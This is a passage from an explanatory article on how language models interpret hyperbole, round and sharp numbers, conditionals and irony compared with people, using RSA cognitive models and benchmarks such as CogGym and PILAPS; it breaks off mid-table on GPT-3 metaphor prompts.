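| Thinks exaggeration is rare | 76% | 2% | 76% |

The listener with no idea of prices reasons correctly from wrong priors, since the cognitive model reaches the same wrong answer from those priors. The listener who ignores goals has all the beliefs needed for the right interpretation but doesn't reach it. The listener who thinks exaggeration is rare would look like a bad reasoner if a researcher ran only the basic version of the model, because that version replaces the listener's false belief about speakers with a correct one. The full version includes the false belief, and its calculated answer matches the listener's direct answer.

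### From results to diagnoses

Real results are less tidy than this, since a language model's answers never match a calculation exactly. The patterns to look for are these:

| Components and direct answers | LM-RSA | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Poor priors | Both versions reproduce the language model's errors | Missing knowledge of prices or attitudes |
| Good priors, poor utterance likelihoods | The basic version fits people, and the full version reproduces the errors | False beliefs about speakers |
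| Good priors and utterance likelihoods, poor direct answers | Both versions fit people, and neither matches the direct answers | Faulty reasoning |
| Everything poor | Neither version fits people | Several faults, or questions that don't work |

The diagnosis of missing knowledge assumes that the question about prices brings out the same beliefs that the language model uses to interpret a remark. A model could be bad at rating prices on a scale from 0 to 1 and still treat a 10,000-dollar kettle as absurd when it reads about one. If so, its direct answers should be better than those of its LM-RSA, which would suggest that it doesn't use the measured priors to interpret remarks.

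For false beliefs about speakers, the main assumption is that the cognitive model's imaginary speaker is the right standard. Step 2 has no human data for this component because Kao and colleagues calculated it instead of surveying people. Researchers can only check whether the cognitive model fits people less well when the language model's utterance likelihoods replace the calculated ones. If it does, the language model may have odd beliefs about speakers. But the question about Bob's laptop is also odd, and people's answers to it might worsen the fit too. Asking people the same questions would settle this.

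Diagnosing faulty reasoning requires the most assumptions. The first is that the cognitive model combines beliefs roughly as people do, which its close fit to their price ratings supports. The second is that the language model can express an interpretation as a probability as well as it can express a prior. The third is that neither of the two comparisons in step 4 is favored, which wasn't entirely true in this case. Tsvilodub and colleagues chose the cost ratio and the exponent λ separately for each LM-RSA to fit people's answers as well as possible. This tuning helps an LM-RSA resemble people but isn't designed to help it resemble the language model's direct answers. The advantage is probably limited, because λ doesn't change the order of the probabilities.

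Even if all of this holds, the diagnosis doesn't explain why the direct answers don't follow from the components. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) distinguishes two explanations for such a gap. A language model may lack some of the ability needed to get from the knowledge to the conclusion, or it may have the ability but not apply it reliably under ordinary questioning. One way to investigate is to give the language model help, such as a reminder of its own earlier answer. According to Saxena and colleagues, if the help works, the ordinary test understated what the language model can achieve, but the help itself may have supplied some of the missing knowledge. If the help fails, a different kind might still have worked.

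Even when all the results are poor, close agreement between the LM-RSA and the direct answers would suggest that the language model is reasoning soundly from bad premises. If they disagree, the language model may have several faults, or it may not have understood the questions or the scale, and the procedure can't distinguish these possibilities.

The table omits the case where a language model gives good direct answers but has poor components. That result would suggest that the model reaches its interpretations in some other way. For example, it may have learned from its training text that people who mention absurd prices are usually complaining. Priors and utterance likelihoods would then poorly describe how the model works, even though its interpretations were good.

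### What simpler tests can tell

This kind of test needs a cognitive model that predicts people's judgments well and human data for the model's components, and few tasks have both. An ordinary benchmark takes less work, and it can rank dozens of language models on thousands of questions and show whether a new one does better than the last.

Results on SimpleToM show how much a single accuracy score can hide. The benchmark tests theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and intentions to others and use them to predict what others do. Saxena and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, answered 51.5% of the questions correctly. Every question has two possible answers, so the score looks like guessing. But Llama correctly answered 99.4% of the questions about what a character knows, 28.9% of those about what the character will do, and 26.2% of those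 about whether the character's behavior was reasonable. The overall score is the average of these three, none of which is close to the 50% that guessing would produce.

Scoring each question separately fixes part of the problem. Gu and colleagues ask the three questions about the same story and record the first one that a language model gets wrong. This locates the error in a series of yes-or-no answers without a cognitive model. It works because the right answers in SimpleToM follow from each other almost automatically. For example, someone who doesn't know that the chips in a can are moldy will pay for them. But beliefs about kettle prices can be slightly or very wrong, and without a calculation it's hard to say how wrong the resulting interpretation should be.

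Researchers can also skip the components and correlate a language model's interpretations with people's. They can then compare how well the language model and a cognitive model predict human judgments. Pan and Bergen (2025) did this in *Are explicit belief representations necessary?* for inferences about what other people believe. Some of the language models they tested were sensitive to the same factors as people, but an RSA model accounted for more of the variation in people's answers. Pan and Bergen suggest that human-like inferences of this kind might require an explicit representation of beliefs. Poor priors could also produce the gap, and comparing final answers can't rule that out. To rule it out, researchers would have to ask the language models for their priors and run the RSA model on those.

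## What did this test show for language models reading number words?

Tsvilodub and colleagues ran this test on number words with three language models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. When asked directly, all three interpreted prices too literally. But their ratings of what the items usually cost, and of how likely buyers were to find each price too high, resembled people's. When the RSA model used those ratings as its priors, its interpretations were also close to people's. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the language models had the necessary knowledge but did not reason with it as people do.

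These are the correlations behind that conclusion:

| What the correlation compares | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers and people's interpretations | 0.41 | 0.528 | 0.365 |
| Price priors and people's price priors | 0.889 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Affect priors and people's affect priors | 0.95 | 0.973 | 0.779 |
| Basic LM-RSA and people's interpretations | above 0.9 | above 0.9 | above 0.9 |
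| Basic LM-RSA and the same language model's direct answers | 0.635 | lower than 0.635 | lower than 0.635 |
| Full LM-RSA and people's interpretations | 0.783 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

### The direct answers

The scenes came from the human study. In each one, a buyer tells a friend what a kettle, a watch or a laptop cost. Tsvilodub and colleagues list 20 prices in the published version of their study: 50, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 dollars, and the three whole numbers above each. They used the same list for the price the buyer states and the price the buyer might really have paid. Each question paired one statement with one possible price.

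Among the language models, Claude came closest to people, with a correlation of 0.528. Its answers therefore account for about 28% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with about 17% for GPT-4o-mini, about 13% for Gemini and about 94% for the cognitive model of Kao and colleagues. These results don't show that the language models recognized any of the exaggerations. A listener who took every statement literally would probably also get a positive correlation, because people give the stated price a high rating when it is an ordinary one.

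The language models also used the scale differently. GPT-4o-mini tended to assign too high a probability to individual combinations of a statement and a price, while Gemini's answers clustered at the two ends of the scale.

To measure hyperbole, Tsvilodub and colleagues added up the probabilities of all prices below the stated one. Only Claude's total rose consistently as the stated price went up, and it matched people best for the kettle. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini consistently gave too little probability to the lower prices.

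The results for the pragmatic halo were stranger. The test measured it as the probability that the item cost exactly the stated price, minus the probability that it cost a slightly different one, up to three dollars away. People show a larger difference for sharp numbers than for round ones, but the language models showed a much larger difference for round numbers, treating "It cost 50 dollars" as a more exact report than "It cost 51 dollars".

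One possible explanation is that round numbers are more common in text. Suppose a language model rates a price mainly by how well it fits the buyer's statement, but also rates round prices a little higher whatever the buyer says. After "50", it might rate 50 dollars at 1.0 and 51 dollars at 0.4. After "51", it might rate 51 dollars at 0.8 and 50 dollars at 0.6. The exact price is then rated 0.6 higher than the other price after "50" but only 0.2 higher after "51", which is a reversed halo. GPT-4's greater success at counting to 30 than to 29 would be a related effect. Tsvilodub and colleagues did not test this explanation.

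### Hearing annoyance in an exaggeration

In the second experiment, the question gave the real and stated prices and asked how likely the buyer was to think the item was expensive. People attribute more annoyance to a buyer who exaggerates than to one who truthfully reports paying the same price. GPT-4o-mini's annoyance ratings were too high and mostly the same for both buyers. Gemini distinguished the two better, but its ratings were also too high. Claude's ratings showed the opposite pattern from people's, too low after exaggerations and too high after true statements.

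Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that this may be a side effect of the trouble with hyperbole or a further difficulty with attitudes. A side effect seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the question already states that the buyer paid 50 dollars and said "500". The language model only has to work out why someone would say something false. It may have treated the false price as a lie or a slip, which would be little evidence that the buyer was annoyed, but people given the same scenes usually took it as a complaint.

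### What the language models knew

The third experiment measured the priors. For the price prior, the question named a price and asked for "the probability that someone buys the electric kettle with this price". For the affect prior, it asked how likely someone who had paid that price was to find it expensive. The buyer said nothing in both cases. This experiment used ten prices: the five round ones and the sharp number just above each.

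The price priors of all three language models correlated with people's at about 0.9. The correlations for affect priors were even higher for GPT-4o-mini and Claude, but only 0.779 for Gemini, which accounts for about 61% of the variation.

These results rule out the simplest explanation, that the language models interpreted "10,000 dollars" literally because they lacked information about kettle prices. But their priors may still have been too inaccurate for interpreting exaggerations, since a correlation can be almost perfect even when a small but important probability is twenty times too high.

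Claude's ratings of expected annoyance could also be higher than people's at every price, despite the correlation of 0.973. That would help explain why it inferred too much annoyance from true statements, and this part of its error would then come from faulty knowledge. Comparing the average ratings would show whether they are higher.

### What the RSA model made of this knowledge

The errors in the priors seem to have little effect on interpretation. Each language model's LM-RSA correlated with people's interpretations above 0.9, not far below the 0.968 that Kao and colleagues reached with people's priors. If poor priors had caused the literal readings, the LM-RSA would have been too literal as well.

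The LM-RSA agreed much less with the direct answers of the language model that had supplied its priors. The highest correlation was 0.635, for GPT-4o-mini, which accounts for about 40% of the variation. This is the main evidence for faulty reasoning, because the language models' interpretations do not follow from their own ratings of prices and attitudes, at least when the RSA model combines those ratings. Faulty reasoning also fits the finding that all three language models' answers came closer to people's when a prompt spelled out some of the reasoning.

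GPT-4o-mini's direct answers resembled its own LM-RSA (0.635) more than they resembled people's interpretations (0.41), so some of its difference from people may come from its priors. Its price prior was the least human-like of the three.

The correlations above 0.9 are weaker evidence about the priors than they appear. Gemini's LM-RSA reached that level with an affect prior that correlated with people's at only 0.779, so the RSA model can evidently match people's interpretations well despite sizable errors in that prior. Its equations include a list of the speaker's possible goals and a reason to exaggerate, and these account for much of the match. Running the RSA model on scrambled priors would show how much the language models' knowledge contributes, but Tsvilodub and colleagues do not report such a test. This objection does not undermine the diagnosis for hyperbole, which requires only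 that the errors in the priors are too small to cause the literal readings.

The diagnosis for the halo has much less support. In the RSA model, the halo depends on the extra effort of saying a sharp number, but Tsvilodub and colleagues did not ask the language models about that effort. They instead chose the cost ratio that made each LM-RSA best fit the human data, which was 1.4 for GPT-4o-mini, 2.0 for Claude and 1.1 for Gemini.

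A ratio of 1.1 produces almost no halo. If a kettle costs either 50 or 51 dollars, the listener would be 76% sure of the exact price after "51" and 74% sure after "50". With the ratio of 3.4 that Kao and colleagues used, these figures were 93% and 68%. Gemini's LM-RSA still correlated with people at above 0.9, so that correlation is very weak evidence about the halo. The reversed halo in the direct answers could come from false beliefs about how people use round numbers or from poor reasoning with correct beliefs, and the basic LM-RSA can't distinguish the two.

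### A second weak spot

The full LM-RSA also includes the language model's assumptions about speakers, taken from its answers to questions like the one about Bob's laptop. The questions varied what the speaker wanted to convey (the price, the attitude or both), how precise the speaker wanted to be, and whether the speaker found the item too expensive. When the speaker wanted to convey only an attitude, Tsvilodub and colleagues combined the answers for different real prices, as the RSA equations require.

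With these answers included, the correlations with people fell from above 0.9 to 0.783 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.80 for Claude and 0.76 for Gemini. The share of variation explained fell from at least 81% to about 61%, 64% and 58%, respectively. The most likely cause is the utterance likelihoods, since they were the new input. The language models may have less human-like beliefs about speakers than about prices and attitudes.

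In the main text, Tsvilodub and colleagues also credit the language models with accurate knowledge of utterance probabilities. In the supplement, they write more cautiously that poor utterance likelihoods might contribute to the poor direct answers. The drop in the correlations favors the more cautious view, so the fault may not lie in reasoning alone.

But beliefs about speakers probably can't explain the whole problem. If a language model's direct answers followed from its priors and its beliefs about speakers, they should fit people about as well as the full LM-RSA does. GPT-4o-mini's full LM-RSA reached 0.783, but its direct answers only 0.41. The gap is smaller for Claude (0.80 versus 0.528) and slightly larger for Gemini (0.76 versus 0.365).

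Measuring how much these beliefs explain would require correlating the full LM-RSA with the direct answers, but Tsvilodub and colleagues report that correlation only for the basic version. The other correlations hardly constrain the missing one. If they all cover the same combinations of statements and prices, GPT-4o-mini's could be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.89. A correlation near the top of that range would mean that false beliefs about speakers account for many of the errors in its direct answers.

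### Beliefs about speakers, or awkward questions?

The drop could also come from how the questions were worded. In the prompt about the laptop, Bob "wants to precisely communicate the price" and also his attitude. People rarely have to predict a remark from a list of the speaker's goals. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, give some reason to suspect that such wording matters. They built language models into larger cognitive models for tasks such as describing an object so that a listener can pick it out, or working out what a speaker implies. The language models were good at suggesting things that someone might say or mean. In evaluating those suggestions, they did better at intuitive judgments than at judgments of theoretical or formal measures. The laptop question is fairly theoretical because it describes Bob in terms of the RSA model's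 goals.

Small habits in using the rating scale could also have a large effect. Suppose a speaker wants to report the exact price, and a language model rates the true statement at 0.9 and each of nine false ones at 0.05. Each rating looks sensible by itself, but the false statements' ratings add up to 0.45, so after rescaling they have a combined probability of one third. The RSA model's speaker would never make any of these false statements. People might use the scale in the same way, so without human answers to these questions it's impossible to tell whether the language models' beliefs about speakers are unusual.

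In one exploratory run, Tsvilodub and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini choose the number itself by completing the buyer's sentence, instead of rating a sentence someone else had written. It produced an average price of 590 dollars when the buyer wanted to convey that the item was too expensive, and 342 dollars otherwise. GPT-4o-mini evidently does connect high numbers with annoyance.

But GPT-4o-mini's prices for the kettle ranged only from 30 to 150 dollars. If it models annoyed buyers as exaggerating within that range, then "10,000 dollars" is a very unlikely complaint, and a literal reading becomes more reasonable, as it does for the listener who thinks exaggeration is rare. This false belief would be limited, since GPT-4o-mini might do better with milder exaggerations than those in the experiment. A single run with one language model can only suggest this possibility.

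### How far the design can be trusted

The biggest difference from the human study is that the language models rated each price in a separate question. People saw ten prices together and could compare them. Someone who rates 10,000 dollars for a kettle and then sees 50 dollars on the same screen may go back and lower the first rating. A language model asked only about 10,000 dollars has no information about the prices in the other questions.

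This difference probably doesn't explain the whole mismatch. The language models also rated the price priors one price at a time, while people rated all ten together, yet the models' ratings were close to people's. In the annoyance experiment, people and models both gave one rating per scene, and the mismatch still appeared.

The order of the questions may also have helped people. Before rating the prices, participants in Kao and colleagues' study rated how likely the buyer was to think the item was expensive. That question draws attention to the buyer's attitude, which a listener must consider to recognize hyperbole. The price questions given to the language models included no such hint.

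Another difference is that the human figures average over many people, while the figures for a language model average over ten answers from one system. Suppose 30% of people are sure that a remark is an exaggeration and 70% are sure that it is literal, so the human average for the exaggerated reading is 0.3. A language model that always answered like the majority would score 0, and would look too literal even though most people agree with it. This is a concern because Gemini tends to answer near 0 or 1. Wu and colleagues found that repeated answers from newer language models vary much less than the answers of different people. Claude Opus, for example, showed only about 10% of the human variability.

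The comparison also favored the LM-RSA because Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted its cost ratio and exponent λ to the human data but did not adjust the direct answers in this way. The best values of λ were 0.41 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.39 for Claude and 0.38 for Gemini. Exponents this low flatten probabilities considerably. If a direct answer gave three prices probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, raising these to the power 0.4 and rescaling would give about 76%, 12% and 12%, which looks much less literal.

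Applying the same adjustment to the direct answers would make the comparison fairer and might narrow the gap. But it couldn't turn a literal reading into a nonliteral one, because it never changes which price is most probable. It also wouldn't help where a language model gave a price a probability of exactly zero. The fitted values of λ are close to the 0.44 that Tsvilodub and colleagues found with people's own priors, so fitting the human data with the language models' priors didn't require unusual settings.

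The study covers only three items, all sold in shops. Claude matched people more closely for the kettle than for the watch or the laptop, so the item makes a difference. The results don't show whether the same diagnosis would hold for waiting times or distances, which people also exaggerate and round.

Three language models are also too few to support the trend Tsvilodub and colleagues see in their results, that models with better priors give better direct answers. The ranking by affect priors matches the ranking by direct answers, with Claude first, GPT-4o-mini second and Gemini third. But the ranking by price priors differs, with GPT-4o-mini last. Even the match for affect priors is weak evidence, because two unrelated rankings of three models agree by chance one time in six.

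All three language models are from 2024. Wu and colleagues reran the number-word experiment on newer models in 2026, with all ten prices in the same question, and still found a mismatch between the models and people.

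## Do newer models still interpret language differently from people?

Newer models still interpret language differently from people in most tests, though the size of the gap depends heavily on the task. The most direct evidence comes from the number-word experiment, which Wu and colleagues included in CogGym and gave to newer language models and 30 new people. The new participants' average answers accounted for 79% of the variation in the original participants' answers, compared with 39% for those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall.

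That may still be progress, since direct answers from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, accounted for only about 13%. But some of the improvement could come from the format, because Gemini 3.1 Pro saw all ten prices in one question.

### A laptop for 51 dollars

Wu and colleagues show one item from this experiment in detail. A friend asks Fred whether his new laptop was expensive, and Fred says, "It cost $51." On average, 66 people gave the literal price a probability of only about 19%, and they also considered $50, $500, $501, $1,000 and $1,001. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the literal price 100% in all ten runs, and GPT-5.2 gave it about 80% on average. Claude Opus 4.7 gave it 90 to 95% in five runs and rated all ten prices equally in the other five, which amounts to 10% each.

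Wu and colleagues say that people treated the number as an imprecise report. Imprecision could explain why people considered 50 dollars, but probably not why they considered 500 or 1,000. The price prior is a more likely reason. A new laptop for 51 dollars is hard to believe, so people look for another explanation, such as a joke or an understatement by someone pleased with a bargain. GPT-5.2 explained one of its answers by writing "Fred explicitly stated the price was $51, indicating a precise and literal value", which doesn't take into account what laptops cost. The item doesn't show whether the model lacked that information or failed to use it. To find out, researchers would have to ask the newer models for their priors, as Tsvilodub and colleagues did with the older ones.

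This is also a single item, which Wu and colleagues picked because the strongest models clearly disagreed with people on it. They call such examples illustrative rather than representative. The 19% figure is also ambiguous. It could mean that everyone was unsure, or that one person in ten was certain of 51 dollars while the other nine rated all ten prices equally.

### Slow progress on everyday judgments

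The 258 experiments in CogGym come from 100 papers and cover topics such as moral judgment, physical reasoning and pragmatics. Wu and colleagues gave them to 50 language models released from April 2024 to April 2026, asking each question ten times. These are the best models' average *R*² values:

| Type of experiment | Best language model | Human reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
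| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Scores rose over the two years, but much more slowly than on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, where the best models now get nearly everything right. The scores of OpenAI's models hardly changed on text, from 0.52 for GPT-4o (2024) to 0.51 for GPT-5.2, but rose from 0.30 to 0.47 on images.

A model's size seems to matter more than its age. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, larger ones matched people better. Once Wu and colleagues took size into account, newer models did not match people significantly better on text.

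They suggest that training explains the slow progress. A computer can check a proof or a program, so developers can generate large numbers of practice problems and reward correct solutions. No such check exists for how people would interpret a remark about a laptop. This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. The study also doesn't cover models released after April 2026, including the strongest ones available at the end of that year.

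Results vary widely between experiments, even within pragmatics. In an experiment on polite speech, Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers accounted for 95% of the variation in people's answers, almost as much as those of a new group of participants (97%). On number words, the model's answers accounted for only 39%. Gemini and Claude Opus also tend to do well and badly on the same experiments, which suggests that the differences come from the tasks rather than from one company's training.

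But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that CogGym's summary scores measure only the mismatch between models and people and don't identify which part of a judgment goes wrong. Many of the original experiments varied one factor at a time, so their data could help locate the error, but nobody has yet analyzed all of them this way.

### Is the gap real?

Models might score low only because the human data are noisy, or because converting old experiments to a new format distorted them. To check, Wu and colleagues reran 15 randomly chosen experiments, with 521 participations in total. On average, the new participants' answers accounted for 84% of the variation in the original ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers accounted for 62%. Noise therefore explains only part of the gap. In three of the 15 experiments, Gemini matched the original participants slightly better than the new participants did.

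Language models may also have read about these experiments during training. Memorized results should make their answers look more human, so this would be a problem if the models had scored well. Wu and colleagues still tested for it by showing models the materials from 175 experiments and asking for the title of each paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro named 29 correctly and Claude Opus 4.7 named five. How close a model came to the correct title was not significantly related to how well it matched people. The test is weak, because a model could have learned a result without remembering the title, but it gives no sign that contamination distorts the scores.

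Superior ability doesn't seem to explain why the models differ from people. The original papers reported how often people were right for only 11 of the 258 experiments. On those, people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. The better Gemini did relative to people, the more closely its answers resembled theirs, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if superior ability caused the mismatch. Eleven experiments are not many, but most of the others involve judgments that have no correct answer, so it's unclear what being better than people would mean there.

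### Promises and pizza

The gap also appears in sentences whose interpretation doesn't depend on a number. If someone says, "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you 50 dollars," listeners normally assume they won't get the money unless they mow the lawn. In standard logic, though, the promise is broken only if they mow it and don't get the money. "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven," which linguists call a biscuit conditional, works differently because the pizza is presumably there whether or not anyone is hungry.

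*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 313 people with 25 language models on both kinds, in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one story, Mary had said that Paul would get 50 euros if he mowed the lawn, and the lawn has not been mowed. The question is whether, based on what Mary says, Paul got the money, and the expected answer is "no". In another, John is not hungry, and the question is whether there is pizza in the oven. The expected answer is "yes".

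People gave the expected answer about 88% of the time for promises and 57% for biscuit conditionals. Most of the models applied one rule to both. Twelve of them, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, stayed close to the logical meaning of "if", under which neither story settles the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected answer to 11% of the promises and 3% of the biscuit conditionals. Another eight read every "if" as "only if", which worked well for promises but not for biscuit conditionals. Llama 3.3, for example, scored 97% on promises and 17% on biscuit conditionals.

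The results were similar in all four languages. Overall accuracy also didn't depend on whether a model was open or closed, how it was built, or whether its developers had trained it for step-by-step reasoning.

Scoring against expected answers can favor a model that is less like people. People infer the pizza only 57% of the time, so a model that always inferred it would get a perfect score, even though one that inferred it about half the time would be more like them. Falcon 7B, a small model, came fairly close to people at 47%, but apparently because it tended to answer "yes" to everything.

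Morosi and colleagues attribute the models' errors to a "Decontextualization Bias", a tendency to rely on the literal form of a sentence without fully using its context. This term describes the pattern more than it explains it. The study doesn't separately test whether the models know that hunger has no effect on what is in an oven, so the models may lack that knowledge or fail to apply it. The wording of the question may also explain the errors. "Based on what Mary says, is it true...?" resembles a question from a logic test, and a model trained on many such tests might treat it as one. If so, the model would have misjudged what the experimenter wanted, and might still understand a real offer of pizza.

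### The effect of thinking for longer

In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of step-by-step reasoning by changing only how long the same model thinks before it answers. Comparing models that have and haven't been trained to reason this way can't isolate that effect, because the models differ in many other ways too. They tested 40 open and seven closed models, including newer ones such as DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.8.

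One question is whether a speaker who says "Some boys play" believes that not all boys play. Listeners usually conclude this, although the sentence would be literally true if every boy played. With more thinking, 30 of the 40 open models became more literal about "some", "or", or both. Qwen3-32B, for example, drew the "not all" conclusion 51 percentage points less often with thinking on than off. GPT-5 drew it 21 points less often at its highest thinking setting than at its lowest.

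To find where the interpretation changed, Kou and colleagues then cut off the models' written reasoning at different lengths and made them answer immediately. Early in the reasoning, the models typically accepted "not all", and later they rejected it. This partly locates the source of the difference, because a model that reaches the everyday reading and then abandons it can't be missing the inference altogether. However, Kou and colleagues point out that an answer forced out of unfinished reasoning doesn't directly show what the model had concluded by then.

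The pattern has exceptions. DeepSeek-V4 drew the "not all" conclusion more often with thinking on, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 became less literal in one answer format but more literal in another. Thinking also tended to help with inferences that depend on the situation, such as working out what an indirect answer means. Recognizing an exaggerated price is more like these inferences, because it requires knowing what the item usually costs. Longer thinking therefore may not make models take hyperbole more literally.

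Kou and colleagues measure how an interpretation changes within a model, not how far it is from people's interpretation. A shift toward the literal reading brings a model closer to people if it had been drawing the "not all" conclusion more often than they do.

### A model that scores above people

The best result for a recent model comes from *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026), a benchmark of 1,886 multiple-choice questions, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese. The questions cover eight kinds of language use, including irony, metaphor, deceit and indirect requests. Some use short stories written for testing, and others use longer dialogue from two television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* and the Chinese series *My Own Swordsman*.

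All eight models did worse on the longer dialogue than on the short stories. Across the three skills tested in both settings, their average accuracy fell from 65% to 50% in English and from 61% to 48% in Chinese. But Gemini 3.5 Flash, a newer Google model than any in CogGym, outscored native speakers on five of the six dialogue tasks:

| Dialogue task | Native speakers | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Average of eight models |
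|---|---|---|---|
| English: finding the punch line | 66% | 78% | 42% |
| English: irony | 85% | 95% | 54% |
| English: hints and evasions | 79% | 87% | 53% |
| Chinese: finding the punch line | 67% | 85% | 42% |
| Chinese: irony | 90% | 95% | 52% |
| Chinese: hints and evasions | 91% | 90% | 49% |

Gemini achieved this with its built-in reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. The human figures come from only ten students per language, so small differences mean little. The punch-line questions are also a doubtful test of understanding, because the correct answer is the line from the original script and a model might recognize a well-known joke. Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names and shortened the scenes, but they kept the dialogue.

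Even without these problems, scoring higher than people isn't evidence that a model interprets language as they do. If 15% of native speakers disagree with the answer key about an ironic remark, a model that almost never does is more accurate by that key but less human-like. Users may want such a model, but its score doesn't show how it would rate the possible prices of a kettle.

Cao and colleagues labeled each wrong answer by the type of mistake. On the longer dialogue, literal readings made up 52% of the models' errors in English and 47% in Chinese, compared with averages of 42% and 15% for people. The human figures are based on few errors, though. In Chinese irony, for instance, the ten participants made only 20 mistakes, three of which were literal.

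The weaker models also made most of the models' errors. Literal readings accounted for 47% of Gemini's errors in English and 17% in Chinese, close to the human figures, although Gemini made only 42 classifiable errors across both languages. The excess of literal readings may therefore come mostly from the weaker models. Sorting errors this way narrows down what went wrong but does not explain why, a limit that Cao and colleagues acknowledge.

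### Similar averages, different spread

In some tasks, models come close to people even on graded judgments. In the party game Wavelength, one player gives a clue to a hidden point on a scale between two opposites, and another player guesses the point. On a scale from 0 (hot) to 100 (cold), someone trying to convey 70 might say "early winter". People who heard this clue guessed 76 on average.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Same Wavelength?*, turned the game into 100 problems and collected 40 human guesses for each. They recruited 708 people for the whole project. The best models guessed almost as accurately as people. With clues written by people, Qwen3 32B's average guess was 9.9 points from the target, compared with 9.0 for people. The average guesses of the best model in each family typically had a correlation above 0.9 with people's.

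These models are older than most of those in CogGym, so newer technology can't explain why they did so much better here than models did on number words. The game's prompt explains that someone chose the clue to convey a point on the scale, and it includes worked examples, so the listener has less to infer. In the number-word task, when a buyer says that a kettle cost 10,000 dollars, the listener also has to figure out what kind of thing the buyer wants to convey. This difference would fit the diagnosis that models have the relevant knowledge but don't consider the speaker's possible goals, though the tasks differ in too many other ways to prove it.

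The models resembled people less when Qiu and colleagues compared the whole range of guesses. People's guesses were spread out, while the models' were concentrated on a few values. Suppose half the people who hear a clue guess 60 and the other half guess 90. A model that always guesses 75 matches their average, but no person guessed 75. Qiu and colleagues measured this difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far, on average, the guesses in one set would have to move to match the other set. In this example, the distance is 15 points.

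A model can also match how much people's interpretations vary but miss the typical interpretation. For example, its guesses could be as varied as people's but all 20 points too high. An average can also mislead when no individual answer is close to it. On CogGym's laptop question, Claude Opus assigned the literal price an average probability of about 51% over ten runs, but no single run came anywhere near that figure.

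*Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) contains a simpler case. "Even Tom passed" suggests that Tom is a weak student, and "Only Tom passed" suggests that he is a strong one. People's ratings of ability averaged 2.07 for sentences with "even" and 4.31 for those with "only". The language model's ratings averaged 1.41 and 5.00, so it made the same distinction but more extremely. It gave every "only" sentence the highest possible rating, whereas people's ratings varied.

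Qiu and colleagues also investigated why adding an RSA model barely improved the guesses. An RSA listener compares the clue with others that the speaker could have given, so poor alternatives could explain the small gain. But when they gave a model alternatives from a stronger or weaker one, its accuracy barely changed. They conclude that the initial guesses are probably too concentrated for RSA to reshape much in this task. Why the guesses are so concentrated remains unclear.

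RSA was more useful for giving clues. When Qwen3 32B produced a clue directly, human listeners missed the target by 15.5 points on average. When it generated 32 candidates and used RSA to weigh them by how a listener would probably interpret each one, the average error fell to 11.9. Clues written by people had the lowest error, at 9.0.

A model can give a narrow range of answers and still estimate the range of people's answers fairly well. Wu and colleagues first asked models the same question repeatedly. GPT-5.2's answers had about 72% of the variability found among people, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's had about 38%. They then asked the models to estimate how a group of people would answer. On a scale where 0 means that two distributions are identical, Gemini's repeated answers had a median distance of 0.29 from people's on text experiments, while its estimates of the group's answers had a median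 distance of 0.11. The average distance between two halves of the human participants was 0.05.

Gemini can evidently predict the range of human answers much better than it can reproduce that range in its own answers. Tsvilodub and colleagues asked the models only for their own ratings of each price, so a model that takes "10,000 dollars" literally when asked what the kettle cost might still predict that most people would hear an exaggeration.

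## Does spelling out the reasoning steps bring models closer to people?

Spelling out the reasoning steps usually brings models closer to people, but the gains vary widely between models, and the simplest steps often help most. In the number-word study, a reminder to think about what things normally cost helped most.

The kind of help that works is a clue to which part of a listener's reasoning was failing. For example, a listener might take "It cost 10,000 dollars" too literally when the speaker is describing a kettle. Advice to think about normal kettle prices should help at once if the listener knows those prices but doesn't apply them, but it won't help a listener who has no idea what kettles cost. If advice about the speaker's goals works instead, the listener was probably neglecting those goals.

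The test can mislead if spelling out the steps also gives the model missing facts or shows it what a good answer looks like. Researchers can check for this by giving the model the same information without the reasoning.

The help for language models is usually a chain-of-thought prompt, which leads a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The prompt often includes one or more worked examples with the steps filled in.

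### Metaphors and GPT-3

In *Psychologically-informed chain-of-thought prompts for metaphor understanding in large language models*, Prystawski, Thibodeau and colleagues (2022) turned steps from cognitive theories of metaphor into prompts for GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. GPT-3 read metaphors such as "A bagpipe is a newborn baby" and chose among four paraphrases. The best one ("A bagpipe is loud") earned 4 points and the worst ("A bagpipe is quiet") earned 1, so random guessing would average 2.5.

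Each prompt contained ten solved examples. In one version, the examples first named the question that the speaker was addressing, such as "How does a bagpipe sound?", then the relevant property of newborn babies, and then the answer. That question plays the same role as the speaker's goal in the number-word model. Other versions served as controls. These are the average scores on 150 new metaphors for Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, and DaVinci, the largest:

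| What the examples contained besides the answer | Curie | DaVinci |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.49 | 3.71 |
| True but irrelevant facts | 2.55 | 3.58 |
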